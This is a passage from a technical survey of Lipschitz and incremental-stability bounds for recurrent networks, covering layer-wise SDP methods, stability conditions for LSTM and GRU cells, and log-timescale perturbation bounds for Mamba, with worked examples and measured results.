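starting from the identity matrix. As long as every M_i has only positive eigenvalues, M_i limits the change Δh_i in that layer's output through the inequality Δh_iᵀ M_i Δh_i ≤ ‖Δx‖². At the end, L² is the largest eigenvalue of W_y M⁻¹ W_yᵀ, where M is the matrix for the last hidden layer.

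No matrix in this process is larger than a layer. ECLipsE chooses each Q_i by looking only one layer ahead, so its bound can be higher than the best one LipSDP could find, but it ran up to several thousand times faster. A cruder variant replaces the small semidefinite programs with a formula. Xu and Sivaranjani's later *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* allows separate slope limits for each neuron and tightens them layer by layer for a given input region. For a small enough region, the bound comes close to the norm of the Jacobian at its centre. A local bound around one input sequence might therefore gain far more than the 1.1% that Hamelbeck and Schiffer gained from limiting inputs to the whole range from −1 to 1.

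Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, also use one small matrix inequality per layer, but they solve all of them together. They prove that for fully connected networks the resulting bound is no looser than LipSDP's. Their derivation treats the layers as successive time steps of a dynamical system and works backwards from the output, tracking how much a difference at each layer can still affect the output. This recursion would give the exact constant if the functions representing that effect were unrestricted. They use only quadratic functions so that a solver can handle them, which loses some accuracy. The method covers residual layers and linear state-space layers, but not nonlinear recurrence.

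Since these methods already treat depth like time, only a small change is needed for a network whose depth really is time. In the forward recursion, the new input at each step adds one term:

M_t = 2Q_t − Q_t (W_h M_{t−1}⁻¹ W_hᵀ + W_x W_xᵀ) Q_t

M_t then bounds Δh_t by the total squared perturbation so far, ‖Δh_0‖² + ‖Δx_1‖² + … + ‖Δx_t‖². For the scalar recurrence with W_x = 1 and W_h = a, the best multiplier gives 1/M_t = a²/M_{t−1} + 1. Starting from M_0 = 1, this yields 1 + a² + … + a^(2N), which matches the exact squared constant when h_0 is in the budget. The work per step does not depend on t, so the total would grow linearly with the length of the sequence. The forward pass would also produce a bound for every intermediate output, without a new program for each.

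Shared weights allow a further saving. If a single pair Q and M works at every step, meaning that

2Q − Q (W_h M⁻¹ W_hᵀ + W_x W_xᵀ) Q − M

has no negative eigenvalue, then ΔhᵀMΔh grows by at most ‖Δx_t‖² per step. For runs that start from the same state, the largest eigenvalue of W_y M⁻¹ W_yᵀ then bounds L² at every length. In the scalar recurrence with a below 1, M = 1 − a² satisfies the condition and gives 1/√(1 − a²), the exact limit of the constants for the last output. This is a version of the contraction test with the inputs included. It gives up the freedom to choose different multipliers at each step, so at a short length it can be looser than RNN-SDP.

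No published work appears to have applied the layer-by-layer methods to an unrolled recurrent network. The closest is *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026), which studies a deep feedforward network in a loop with a linear system that has a state, such as a controller acting on a machine. It gives an incremental gain that is valid at every length, and the matrices in its test depend on the widths of the network's last two layers but not on its depth. A plain recurrent network is a special case of such a loop, in which the linear part stores the hidden state until the next step. But its update has a single layer, so the method has no depth to compress within a step. The method would help most with recurrent networks whose update is itself a deep network.

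### What a fixed length leaves open

A controller that plans ten steps ahead and then restarts from a new estimate needs a bound for only those ten steps. RNN-SDP suits this case well because its program is small, and its bound is close to the true constant and accounts for errors in the starting state.

If a network runs indefinitely, a curve that has levelled off by step 100 does not prove that it stays level. Suppose a network contains one extra ReLU neuron that multiplies its own state by 1.2 at each step and receives the input with a weight of 10⁻¹². With the initial state fixed, this neuron adds only about 0.0001 to the output's sensitivity at step 100, too little to notice in a plot. By step 200 it adds about 10,000. This cannot happen in the tank networks, but the guarantee comes from ‖W_h‖ being below 1, not from RNN-SDP.

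A program for a fixed length can still help prove a bound for all lengths if it covers a block of steps that then repeats. If two runs receive the same inputs throughout a block of k steps, a program can compute a bound p on how much the block enlarges the difference between their states. When p is below 1, differences shrink from block to block, even if some single steps enlarge them. Matrix A from the previous section can double a difference in one step, but over ten steps its rescaled norm proves that p is at most 4 × 0.81¹⁰, or about 0.49, and the semidefinite bound is never worse than that. If the inputs instead differ by at most E in total Euclidean size within each block, and q bounds the effect of these differences on the state at the end of the block, per unit of size, then two runs with the same initial state differ by at most qE/(1 − p) at the end of any block, however many blocks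 there are. The block needs separate programs for p and q. RNN-SDP's own constant cannot replace p, because it measures the change in the output instead of the state and combines the effects of the inputs and the initial state in one number.

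## What do the gates of LSTMs and GRUs do to the bound?

The two standard gated cells, the long short-term memory (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), multiply parts of their state by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the current input and the previous hidden state. The semidefinite and contraction tests for plain networks do not cover these cells directly, because those tests require activations whose slopes lie in a fixed interval. Gating multiplies two quantities that both change, and the slope of the product with respect to one is the other, which may be large.

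### The LSTM step and its derivative

An LSTM carries two vectors forward, the hidden state h_t and a cell state c_t that serves as its longer-term memory. At each step it computes a forget gate f_t, an input gate i_t, an output gate o_t and a candidate g_t for new content:

f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t−1} + b_f)

i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t−1} + b_i)

o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t−1} + b_o)

g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t−1} + b_g)

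c_t = f_t ∘ c_{t−1} + i_t ∘ g_t

h_t = o_t ∘ tanh(c_t)

Here σ is the sigmoid and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The cell has four input matrices W and four recurrent matrices U, where a plain network has one of each. Differentiating the cell state gives

∂c_t/∂c_{t−1} = diag(f_t)

∂c_t/∂h_{t−1} = diag(c_{t−1}) S_f U_f + diag(g_t) S_i U_i + diag(i_t) S_g U_g

where diag(v) is the diagonal matrix with the entries of v. The diagonal matrices S contain the activation slopes, which are at most 1/4 for the gates and 1 for the candidate. The new hidden state depends on c_t through tanh and on h_{t−1} through the output gate, which adds a term diag(tanh(c_t)) S_o U_o.

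A perturbation of the cell state can therefore reach later steps by two routes. On the direct route, each step only multiplies it by the forget gate, which is below 1, so it cannot grow. It hardly fades if the gate is near 1, which is how an LSTM retains information over long periods. The other route goes through the hidden state into all three gates and the candidate. The resulting change in the forget gate is multiplied by the cell state. A change of input also enters through the gates and the candidate, with W in place of U.

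### Why the cell state needs a limit

Miller and Hardt point out that the LSTM's one-step map is not Lipschitz unless the cell state is bounded. The forget gate multiplies the previous cell state c_{t−1}, so no single constant covers all cell states. For example, in a single unit with U_f = 1 and a forget gate at 0.5, where the sigmoid is steepest, raising h_{t−1} by 0.01 raises the gate by 0.0025. Through the forget gate, this changes c_t by 0.0025 if c_{t−1} is 1, but by 2.5 if c_{t−1} is 1,000.

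The cell state stays bounded if the forget gate never exceeds some value f̄ below 1. The new content i_t ∘ g_t has entries between −1 and 1, so in absolute value no entry of the cell state exceeds f̄ times its previous limit plus 1. Starting from zero, this gives

|c_t| ≤ 1 + f̄ + f̄² + … ≤ 1/(1 − f̄)

The limit is 10 at f̄ = 0.9 and 100 at f̄ = 0.99.

Such an f̄ exists only if the inputs are bounded, because a large enough input can bring the sigmoid arbitrarily close to 1. If the forget gate's total input is at most s, then 1/(1 − f̄) equals 1 + e^s. The limit on the cell state grows exponentially with s, reaching 10 when s is about 2.2 and 100 when s is about 4.6. For inputs between −1 and 1, s is at most the largest row sum of the absolute values in W_f, U_f and b_f, since the hidden state also lies between −1 and 1. With unbounded inputs, a cell that starts at zero can grow by at most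 1 per step, so the Lipschitz constant is finite for each fixed sequence length but may increase with the length.

A gate that depends only on the input still multiplies the state, as in the gated cell of *The Cost of Long Memory* (2026). The cell's derivative with respect to the input contains the gate's derivative times the state, so the bound on the cell's input derivative holds only for states inside a box.

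### The GRU

A GRU has no separate cell state. It blends the old hidden state with a candidate n_t:

z_t = σ(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t−1} + b_z)

r_t = σ(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t−1} + b_r)

n_t = tanh(W_n x_t + U_n (r_t ∘ h_{t−1}) + b_n)

h_t = z_t ∘ h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) ∘ n_t

Each entry of h_t is a weighted average of an old entry and a number between −1 and 1. A state that starts in this range therefore stays in it, whatever the inputs, as *Lightweight Gated Recurrent Unit Variants for Real-Time Channel Prediction* (2026) proves by induction. The one-step Jacobian is

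diag(z_t) + diag(h_{t−1} − n_t) S_z U_z + diag(1 − z_t) S_n U_n (diag(r_t) + diag(h_{t−1}) S_r U_r)

In a GRU, the update gate's slope is multiplied by a difference of at most 2, so every step has a finite Lipschitz constant even with unbounded inputs.

Keeping that constant below 1 is harder. *Orthogonal Gated Recurrent Unit with Neumann-Cayley Transformation* (2022) bounds the Jacobian's Euclidean norm by a sum that contains the largest entry of z_t and the largest entry of 1 − z_t. These can belong to different neurons and add up to almost 2. In the maximum norm, each neuron has its own row, where the two weights always add up to 1. If z̄ is the largest possible value of the update gate, every row sum stays below 1 when

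‖U_z‖/(2(1 − z̄)) + ‖U_n‖ (1 + ‖U_r‖/4) < 1

where ‖U‖ stands for the largest row sum of absolute values. This condition again needs bounded inputs to keep z̄ below 1. *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* (2020) derives maximum-norm conditions for GRUs with inputs between −1 and 1.

Ordinary training does not enforce such a condition, so two copies of a standard GRU may never converge under the same inputs. For that reason, *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) replaces the update gate with a fixed decay rate.

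### Incremental input-to-state stability

Control theorists state their results on gated cells in terms of incremental input-to-state stability. Write s_t for the whole state, which for an LSTM is c_t and h_t together. The property requires two functions β and γ such that

‖s_t − s_t′‖ ≤ β(‖s_0 − s_0′‖, t) + γ(max ‖x_k − x_k′‖)

for every t, every pair of initial states in a stated set and every pair of input sequences in a stated range. The maximum is over all steps so far. The function β covers the difference between the initial states and fades to zero over time. The function γ covers the largest input difference at any one step, is zero when the inputs agree, and does not depend on t. If γ simply multiplies by a number, that number is a Lipschitz bound for a per-step budget, valid at every length. Contraction alone concerns only the fading of initial differences. Schulze and colleagues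 note that it does not quantify sensitivity to different inputs.

Ordinary input-to-state stability has a similar name but is a much weaker property, because it bounds the size of the state in a single run and does not compare two runs.

### Miller and Hardt's conditions

To compare two runs, one splits the change in a product into two parts:

f ∘ c − f′ ∘ c′ = f ∘ (c − c′) + (f − f′) ∘ c′

The forget gate bounds the first part, and the bound on the cell state bounds the second. *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit neural networks* (2026) uses the same step for a cell with a single gate.

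Miller and Hardt apply it in the maximum norm. Their proof shows that an LSTM contracts if

f̄ + (‖U_i‖ + ‖U_f‖/(1 − f̄) + ‖U_o‖)/4 + ‖U_g‖ < 1

with row sums as norms. They guarantee this by giving each of the four matrices a quarter of the available margin, 1 − f̄. With f̄ = 0.9, the row sums of U_i and U_o must be below 0.1, those of U_g at most 0.025 and those of U_f below 0.01. In the Euclidean norm, the contraction may appear only after several steps, a number that grows with the logarithm of the number of neurons.

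Miller and Hardt call these conditions "fairly restrictive", and their ordinary language models violated them. But when they used gradient ascent to search for pairs of hidden states that move apart on input sequences from the data, they found no pair that was farther apart after about 80 steps in the character model, or about 100 in the word model, than at the start.

Some LSTMs whose Jacobian products shrink still fail every maximum-norm test, however the neurons are weighted, because the test sums absolute values along each row and so ignores signs. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) constructs an example in which the matrix of absolute values has a spectral radius above 1. The same problem affects interval boxes.

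### The two-by-two matrix condition

Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues (2019), in *Model predictive control design for dynamical systems learned by Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, follow the Euclidean lengths of the differences in c and h separately. Let ī, ō and ḡ be the largest possible absolute values of the other two gates and the candidate. The cell state then stays within c̄ = ī ḡ/(1 − f̄), which is smaller than 1/(1 − f̄). The two lengths obey

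(‖Δc_t‖, ‖Δh_t‖) ≤ A (‖Δc_{t−1}‖, ‖Δh_{t−1}‖) + B ‖Δx_t‖

where A has rows (f̄, α) and (ō f̄, ō α + ¼ tanh(c̄) ‖U_o‖), and

α = ¼ c̄ ‖U_f‖ + ¼ ḡ ‖U_i‖ + ī ‖U_g‖

These are spectral norms, although the limits on the gates still come from row sums. A has no negative entries, so the differences fade if its spectral radius is below 1. The LSTM is then incrementally input-to-state stable, and (I − A)⁻¹B bounds its response to input changes at every length, where I is the identity matrix and B is the second column of A with W in place of U. *Robust offset-free constrained Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (Schimperna and Magni, 2023) uses this inequality to tighten a controller's output limits enough to absorb errors in the estimated state. The paper's formula for α has the candidate's recurrent matrix where the derivation requires U_i, so a reader who copies it may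 compute too small a bound.

The test assumes that every gate takes its extreme value at every step, which makes it strict for cells with long memory. Passing it requires ō α < 1 − f̄, and therefore

‖U_f‖ < 4(1 − f̄)² / (ō ī ḡ)

If f̄ = 0.99 and the other limits are near 1, ‖U_f‖ must be below about 0.0004. A cell that can retain information for hundreds of steps therefore satisfies the condition only if its forget gate barely depends on the hidden state.

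### The infinity-norm condition

De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity-Norm-Based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, derive a much shorter condition:

f̄ + ī ‖U_g‖ < 1

where ‖U_g‖ is the largest row sum. The comparable Euclidean condition of Terzi and colleagues is f̄ + ō ī ‖U_g‖ < 1, with the spectral norm. Leaving out the output gate simplifies training but makes the condition stricter whenever the two norms are equal. The spectral radius of De Carli and colleagues' own matrix would bring the factor ō back. An earlier condition, by Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Neural Networks*, is stricter about the forget gate. It requires (1 + ō) f̄ < 1, and since the formula for ō never gives less than 0.5, f̄ must be below 2/3. A separate inequality, (1 + ō) ī ‖U_g‖ < 1 with the largest column sum as the norm, limits the candidate's weights.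 Some LSTMs pass this pair of inequalities and fail De Carli and colleagues' condition, and others do the reverse.

These three conditions guarantee only ordinary input-to-state stability, which is not enough for a Lipschitz bound. For example, a single unit with U_g = 0 automatically satisfies De Carli and colleagues' condition. If its forget gate is σ(8h − 4), its new content i ∘ g is fixed at 0.1 and its output gate is fixed at 0.98, the unit has two stable resting states, with c at about 0.10 and 4.8. A large cell state keeps the forget gate open, which preserves the state, while a small one closes the gate. Two runs with the same inputs can therefore stay apart forever.

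### Relaxed conditions and a worked example

*Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025) tightens the two-by-two condition by repeating its first step. The original gate limits assume that the hidden state can reach 1, but it is at most ō tanh(c̄). Using this smaller value gives smaller gate limits, which in turn lower ō and c̄. After k repetitions, the matrix A has smaller entries and its spectral radius is never larger than before. With k = 0, the condition is the same as that of Terzi and colleagues. The initial state must lie in the smaller region, which always contains the zero state.

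Suppose an LSTM has one unit, inputs between −1 and 1, all four input weights equal to 0.1, all four recurrent weights equal to 0.5 and no biases. Every gate limit is initially σ(0.6) = 0.646, the candidate's limit is 0.537 and c̄ is 0.98. The spectral radius of A is 1.010, so the two-by-two condition narrowly fails. But the hidden state cannot exceed 0.486. Repeating the calculation once with this value lowers the spectral radius to 0.83, and further repetitions bring it closer to 0.705.

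| Condition | Norms | Guarantee | Number that must be below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and Hardt | Row sums | Contraction | 1.75 |
| Terzi and colleagues | Spectral norms, row sums for gate limits | Incremental stability | 1.01 |
| Yoshihara and colleagues, many repetitions | Spectral norms, row sums for gate limits | Incremental stability | 0.70 |
| De Carli and colleagues | Row sums | Bounded state only | 0.97 |

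(For Miller and Hardt, the number is the left side of their underlying inequality. With one unit, row sums and spectral norms are equal, so the differences come from the methods.)

For runs from a zero state, (I − A)⁻¹B then limits the change in h to 0.120 times the largest input change. If the inputs are held near 1 and all shift by the same small amount, h eventually moves by 0.112 times that amount, so the bound is at most about 7% too high. The bound is this accurate because all the weights are positive, so a constant input of 1 drives every gate towards its limit, as the analysis assumes.

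### Measurements on test systems

Yoshihara and colleagues tested 20 random one-unit LSTMs, also with nonnegative input and recurrent weights. Raising k from 0 to 20 lowered the spectral radius by 32% on average, and all 20 LSTMs then satisfied the condition. They also trained 22-unit LSTMs to predict the water levels in two connected tanks. For these LSTMs, repetition brought a much smaller improvement in the bound on recovery time, which is the time an LSTM needs to return to normal after a disturbance.

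For the tank network with ordinary training, A had a spectral radius of 1.5 × 10¹¹, so the condition gave no finite bound. The network still recovered after a brief error in the level readings. The spectral radius can be this large because the limit on the cell state grows exponentially with the row sums in the forget gate. A row sum of about 25, which is not unusual with 22 hidden units, gives a limit of about 7 × 10¹⁰.

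A second network, trained with a penalty on the spectral radius, reached 0.948 and had a guaranteed recovery time of 19.3. Its measured recovery time was about 1, against 21 to 24 for the ordinary network in the same units. But its output deviated more during the disturbance. When the readings were off by 1, the largest deviation was 0.21, compared with 0.03 for the ordinary network. When they were off by 9, it was 2.80, compared with 1.23. Faster recovery therefore did not make the network less sensitive to its current input. Yoshihara and colleagues leave an explicit bound on that sensitivity to future work, although the inequality in their proof already contains one, (I − A)⁻¹B.

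De Carli and colleagues modelled an industrial oven that shrinks plastic film around packs of bottles, using 12 experiments of 2 to 7.5 hours each. The three-layer LSTM and three-layer GRU trained with their penalty satisfied the respective stability conditions, while the versions with ordinary training did not. The stable LSTM's temperature predictions had the best median fit in the one test experiment, slightly ahead of the stable GRU's, so enforcing stability did not reduce accuracy there. They did not measure how the networks responded to perturbed inputs.

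### Stacked layers

In a stacked LSTM, each layer reads the hidden state of the layer below. *Deep Long-Short Term Memory networks* (Bonassi, La Bella and colleagues, 2023) proves that the stack is incrementally input-to-state stable if every layer satisfies the two-by-two condition. Differences between two trajectories pass only from lower layers to higher ones, so the matrix for the stack is block triangular and its eigenvalues are those of the separate layers' matrices. Bonassi and colleagues enforced the condition in a network with two layers of eight units that predicts pressures in a car's electronic braking system, and it reached a fit of 88.6% on the test data.

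The bound gets worse with each layer because the layers' input gains multiply. Three layers that each amplify by at most 5 give a bound of 125, which is loose in the same way as the product bound for feedforward networks. Forgetting can also take longer. In Yoshihara and colleagues' formula for two layers with the same rate ρ, the effect of an initial difference in the lower layer includes the factor (t + 1)ρ^t. At ρ = 0.9, this factor rises to about 3.9 before it falls.

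Upper layers also tend to have higher gate limits, because the formula allows every unit in the layer below to reach 1 at the same time. If the lower layer has 64 units and each connects to a forget gate with weight 0.1, they contribute up to 6.4 to the gate's total input. That alone raises the limit on the cell state, 1/(1 − f̄), to about 600. Replacing 1 with the lower layer's tighter limit on its hidden state would reduce this figure without changing the network.

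## How do bounds behave in state-space models such as Mamba?

Gated cells are hard to bound because their gates depend on the hidden state, so an error in the state also changes how much of the state the cell keeps. State-space models remove this feedback. Within a layer, the hidden state passes through no activation function and does not affect its own transition, and the nonlinear operations are between the layers.

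### The linear recurrence

A state-space model starts from a linear differential equation, dh/dt = Ah + Bx, with output y = Ch. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, turn it into a recurrence by holding each input constant for a length of time, the timescale, and solving the equation exactly over that interval. They write Δ for the timescale, but τ avoids confusion with differences such as Δh. In Mamba, A is diagonal with negative entries, so each entry of the state follows its own recurrence. For an entry −λ of A and the matching entry b of B, this is

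h_t = a h_{t−1} + (1 − a)(b/λ) x_t, with a = e^(−λτ)

Since λ and τ are positive, a lies between 0 and 1.

Apart from the factor b/λ, this is the scalar recurrence from earlier with an input weight of 1 − a. Without that weight, the constant for a per-step budget over all lengths is 1/(1 − a), or 1,000 at a = 0.999. Here the weight cancels the 1/(1 − a), leaving |b|/λ however close a is to 1. A slow entry can retain inputs for thousands of steps without a large constant because each new input changes it very little. If the output sums several state entries with readout weights c_n, the constant is at most the sum of |c_n b_n|/λ_n.

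The diagonal form also makes the spectral norm equal to the spectral radius, since both are the largest absolute entry. A perturbation of the state therefore cannot grow for a few steps before it fades. An input's influence decays with age, which favours recent inputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) describes this recency bias as intrinsic to state-space models and finds that it makes Mamba more susceptible to perturbations of nearby tokens.

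### What selection changes

A recurrence with fixed coefficients a and b applies the same update to every input, so it cannot store one token and skip the next. Gu and Dao show this limitation with a task called selective copying, in which a model must reproduce certain tokens scattered at irregular positions among irrelevant ones.

Mamba therefore computes τ, B and C from the current input, a mechanism that Gu and Dao call selection. The timescale is τ_t = softplus(z_t), where softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z) and z_t is a linear function of the layer's input plus a constant. Writing m_t for b_t x_t/λ, the recurrence becomes

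h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + (1 − a_t) m_t, with a_t = e^(−λτ_t)

Each step takes a weighted average of the old state and m_t, the equilibrium where the state would settle if the input stayed the same. A large timescale nearly replaces the state with m_t, and a timescale near zero leaves the state almost unchanged. When λ = 1, the input weight 1 − a_t equals the sigmoid of z_t, so it works like the update gate of a GRU, except that it does not depend on the previous state.

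An error in the state still shrinks, because each step multiplies it by a_t, which is below 1 whatever the input. With non-diagonal matrices that vary between steps, errors can grow even if the powers of each matrix converge to zero. The powers of the test matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) do, as do those of its transpose, but alternating the two can enlarge a vector about 4.5-fold every two steps. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness*, therefore require extra conditions for general systems with varying matrices.

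A changed input alters both the decay a_t and the equilibrium. Suppose λ = 1, the old state is 1, the equilibrium is −1 and τ is 0.1. Raising τ to 0.11 lowers a_t from 0.905 to 0.896, which lowers the new state by 0.018 even if the equilibrium stays the same. With the equilibrium fixed, the change in the new state is the change in a_t multiplied by the distance between the old state and the equilibrium, so a bound needs a limit on that distance.

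A selective layer without normalisation has no finite global Lipschitz constant if its inputs are unbounded, because B_t, C_t and x_t all grow with the input and the output contains their product. Cao and colleagues assume that the inputs lie in a known bounded set. *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* (Humphries and Midgley, 2026) instead studies blocks that begin with layer normalisation, which rescales every input vector into a bounded set.

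### Measuring the timescale error by subtraction

Take two runs from the same starting state and mark the second with a prime. Let M be a limit on the size of the second run's equilibria and of the starting state, and let η be a limit on |m_t − m_t′|. Since each state is a weighted average of the previous state and an equilibrium, the second run's state never leaves the range from −M to M. Subtracting the two updates gives

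h_t − h_t′ = a_t (h_{t−1} − h_{t−1}′) + (1 − a_t)(m_t − m_t′) + (a_t − a_t′)(h_{t−1}′ − m_t′)

The last term contains the effect of selection. Its second factor is at most 2M.

Suppose that the timescales differ by at most κ at each step. The function e^(−λτ) never falls faster than at rate λ, so a_t and a_t′ differ by at most λκ, and each step can add 2Mλκ to the gap. After T steps,

|h_T − h_T′| ≤ η + 2MλκT

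Cao and colleagues' bound has this form and grows linearly with length. With λ = M = 1, η = 0 and κ = 0.001, it is 0.2 after 100 steps. After 1,000 steps it is 2, which adds no information because two states between −1 and 1 can't differ by more than 2.

A positive floor on the timescale stops the growth, because each later step then shrinks earlier errors by at least a fixed factor. With a floor of τ_min, the selection term levels off at 2Mλκ/(e^(λτ_min) − 1), which is close to 2Mκ/τ_min when the floor is small. In the example, a floor of 0.01 keeps the bound below 0.2 at every length. But softplus has no positive minimum. If z can fall to −48, the floor is about 10⁻²¹, and the term levels off at a value too large to be useful.

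Some pairs of runs that meet the additive condition do drift apart this way. Suppose both runs start at M with every equilibrium at −M, and the first run's timescale is almost zero while the second's is κ. The first state hardly moves and the second moves towards −M, so the gap initially grows by about 2Mλκ per step. But a small change to Mamba's input cannot produce this pair. When z is very negative, softplus(z) is almost e^z, so a small change in z changes the timescale by only a small percentage. Raising the timescale from 0.000001 to 0.001, for example, requires z to rise by about 6.9. The additive condition does not account for this limit on percentage change.

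### Measuring it on a log scale

Humphries and Midgley instead limit the difference between the logarithms of the two timescales to ρ at every step, so neither timescale is more than e^ρ times the other. For softplus, the slope of ln τ with respect to z is always below 1, so any limit on the change in z also serves as ρ.

Their key lemma states that

|a_t − a_t′| ≤ (e^ρ − 1)(1 − a_t)

The decay can change by at most a fixed fraction of the input weight. As a function of s = λτ, the input weight is w = 1 − e^(−s), which starts at zero and flattens as s grows. Multiplying s by a factor k > 1 therefore multiplies the weight by at most k, and dividing s by k divides the weight by at most k. The new weight lies between w/k and kw, so it differs from w by at most (k − 1)w. The decay a_t changes by the same amount as the weight, so setting k = e^ρ gives the lemma.

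The two ways of measuring a change in timescale, by ln τ or by λτ, differ most when the timescale is small. At λτ = 0.0001, the input weight is also about 0.0001. Changing ln τ by 0.1 changes the decay by at most 10.5% of that weight, whereas adding 0.01 to λτ changes the decay by 99.5 times that weight.

Putting the lemma into the equation for the gap gives

|h_t − h_t′| ≤ a_t |h_{t−1} − h_{t−1}′| + (1 − a_t) E, with E = η + 2M(e^ρ − 1)

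The right side is a weighted average of the previous gap and E, so the gap, which starts at zero, never exceeds E. Two runs from a common start therefore stay within η + 2M(e^ρ − 1) of each other at every sequence length. This requires no lower bound on the timescale, because a step with a tiny timescale adds almost no new error, even though it barely shrinks the old error.

How much could a better proof improve this? Humphries and Midgley construct runs whose gap comes arbitrarily close to

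η + 2M tanh(ρ/2)

In the construction, the second run's equilibrium alternates between M and −M, and all timescales are very small. The first run's timescale is e^ρ times the second's when the equilibrium is near M and e^(−ρ) times the second's when it is near −M. Each run's state settles close to a weighted average of the two equilibria. If η = 0, the first settles near M tanh(ρ/2) and the second near −M tanh(ρ/2).

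Any bound that uses only M, η and ρ must be at least this large. With M = 1, η = 0 and ρ = 0.1, the largest possible gap lies between 0.100 and 0.210. For small ρ, the bound is at most about twice the best possible one. Gradient ascent over sequences of up to 1,000 steps found no gap above the constructed value. That value may therefore be the exact worst case, but nobody has proved it.

Mamba's released code replaces the exact solution's input term with a simpler one, τ_t b_t x_t. The step is still a weighted average, but the equilibrium is multiplied by λτ_t/(1 − e^(−λτ_t)), which grows with the timescale τ_t. The theorem then requires an upper limit on τ and has larger constants, but it still requires no lower limit.

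### The order-book experiment

Humphries and Midgley tested the bounds on data from a limit order book, the running list of offers to buy and sell a security. Updates to the book have no natural end, so a model may run far beyond the length of its training sequences. The data covered one day of updates for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, and had about 4.55 million rows with 43 inputs each. A model with two Mamba blocks used each window of 100 updates to predict the price change over the next 100.

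One version of the model kept every timescale between 0.001 and 0.1, and the other used softplus. For each block, Humphries and Midgley computed a limit, valid for all inputs, on how much the output can change per unit of change in the normalised input, with the same size limit at every step. They then replaced the log-scale bound with a slightly sharpened form of Cao and colleagues' additive bound and left the rest of the calculation unchanged.

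| Timescale | Block | Log-scale bound, any length | Additive bound, 5,000 steps | Additive bound with floor, any length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.1 | First | 9.34 × 10⁶ | 5.04 × 10⁹ | 2.16 × 10⁸ |
| 0.001 to 0.1 | Second | 6.08 × 10⁶ | 3.27 × 10⁹ | 1.37 × 10⁸ |
| Softplus | First | 1.85 × 10⁷ | 3.59 × 10¹¹ | 3.93 × 10²⁶ |
| Softplus | Second | 1.46 × 10⁷ | 2.87 × 10¹¹ | 4.11 × 10²² |

With the bounded timescale, the additive bound is tighter than the log-scale bound for about the first 8 steps, but about 540 times as large at 5,000 steps. A floor limits the ratio to 22 or 23. This limit depends mainly on the chosen range of timescales, whose ends differ by a factor of 100. With softplus, the additive bound is larger at every length and about 20,000 times as large at 5,000 steps, and the floor is far too small to help.

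Even the log-scale bounds are very large. If every normalised input changes by one millionth, the bound for the first block with the bounded timescale still allows the output to change by about 9. Gradient attacks on four held-out windows at each of four lengths changed every block's output by less than 0.0001. The bounds allow changes 3 × 10⁵ to 3 × 10⁶ times as large as the largest that the attacks found. Attacks can miss the worst perturbation, so the true slack may be smaller.

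The attacks support a bound that stays flat as sequences get longer. When sequence length increased from 10 to 5,000 steps, the strongest effect they found grew by a factor of 1.4 to 7.3, while the additive bound without a floor grew by a factor of at least 445. Part of the growth in the attacks' measured effect came from having more output positions to search.

### Where the slack arises

To locate the slack, Humphries and Midgley divided the certified change after each stage of a block by the largest change that random perturbations produced there. For the first block with the bounded timescale, the ratio was 8.2 at the input to the recurrence, 537 at the equilibria, 15,400 at the state, 324,000 at the readout and 46.5 million at the block's output. Random perturbations are much weaker than attacks, so these ratios overstate the slack.

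In every block, the ratio increased most after the recurrence, where Mamba multiplies the readout by another gate and then mixes the channels with an output matrix. Together these two operations raised the ratio by a factor of 98 to 147, compared with 18 to 39 for the recurrence and 14 to 29 for the readout. The theorem's bound can be at most about twice too large when ρ is small, so most of the recurrence's factor must come from the values of M, η and ρ used in the bound, or from the weakness of the random perturbations.

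Those values describe a worst case that probably never occurs. The calculation finds the range of each quantity separately, then combines their worst values as if they occurred together. In the real network, all of these quantities depend on the same input, so a state at M and an equilibrium at −M, for example, may never coincide with the input that makes the timescale most sensitive.

A bound around a known input avoids most of this loss. Humphries and Midgley followed perturbations along the attacked windows and replaced 2M with the actual distance between the state and the equilibrium. For perturbations of up to 0.0001, the bound was at most 12.7 times the strongest attack. Leaving out the log scale changed the bound by at most 0.034%, because a small percentage change in the timescale converts directly into an absolute one when the timescale at each step is known. The log scale therefore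 helps with guarantees for all inputs, where the timescale can take any value in its range.

These bounds do not yet certify a deployed model. They cover one block at a time and start after its normalisation, which can also amplify changes. In the blocks with the bounded timescale, the normalisation's Jacobian had a maximum-norm gain of at most 3.9 on real inputs but about 653 on an input whose entries are all equal. A bound for all inputs has to allow for the larger value. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. For a perturbation of one millionth in 32-bit arithmetic, the possible rounding errors of two runs exceed the certified change in about half of the state entries.

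### What other stability results hold fixed

Several other papers prove that Mamba is stable, but they compare different pairs of runs. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon, 2024) shows that the largest Lyapunov exponent of the recurrence is at most zero. The proof multiplies the decays a_t, which all lie between 0 and 1, so the product cannot grow. It keeps τ, B and C at their original values, so it covers an error in the state but not the effect of a changed input on the timescale. An exponent of zero would also be consistent with the linear growth in the additive bound.

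Their experiments tested the effect of rounding. Running pretrained Mamba models in two 16-bit formats instead of 32-bit arithmetic changed their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 0.10 and 0.48 percentage points on average. For Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text, the changes were 0.13 and 0.41 points. Rounding errors are not chosen to cause harm, so these small changes are weak evidence of how the models would respond to attacks.

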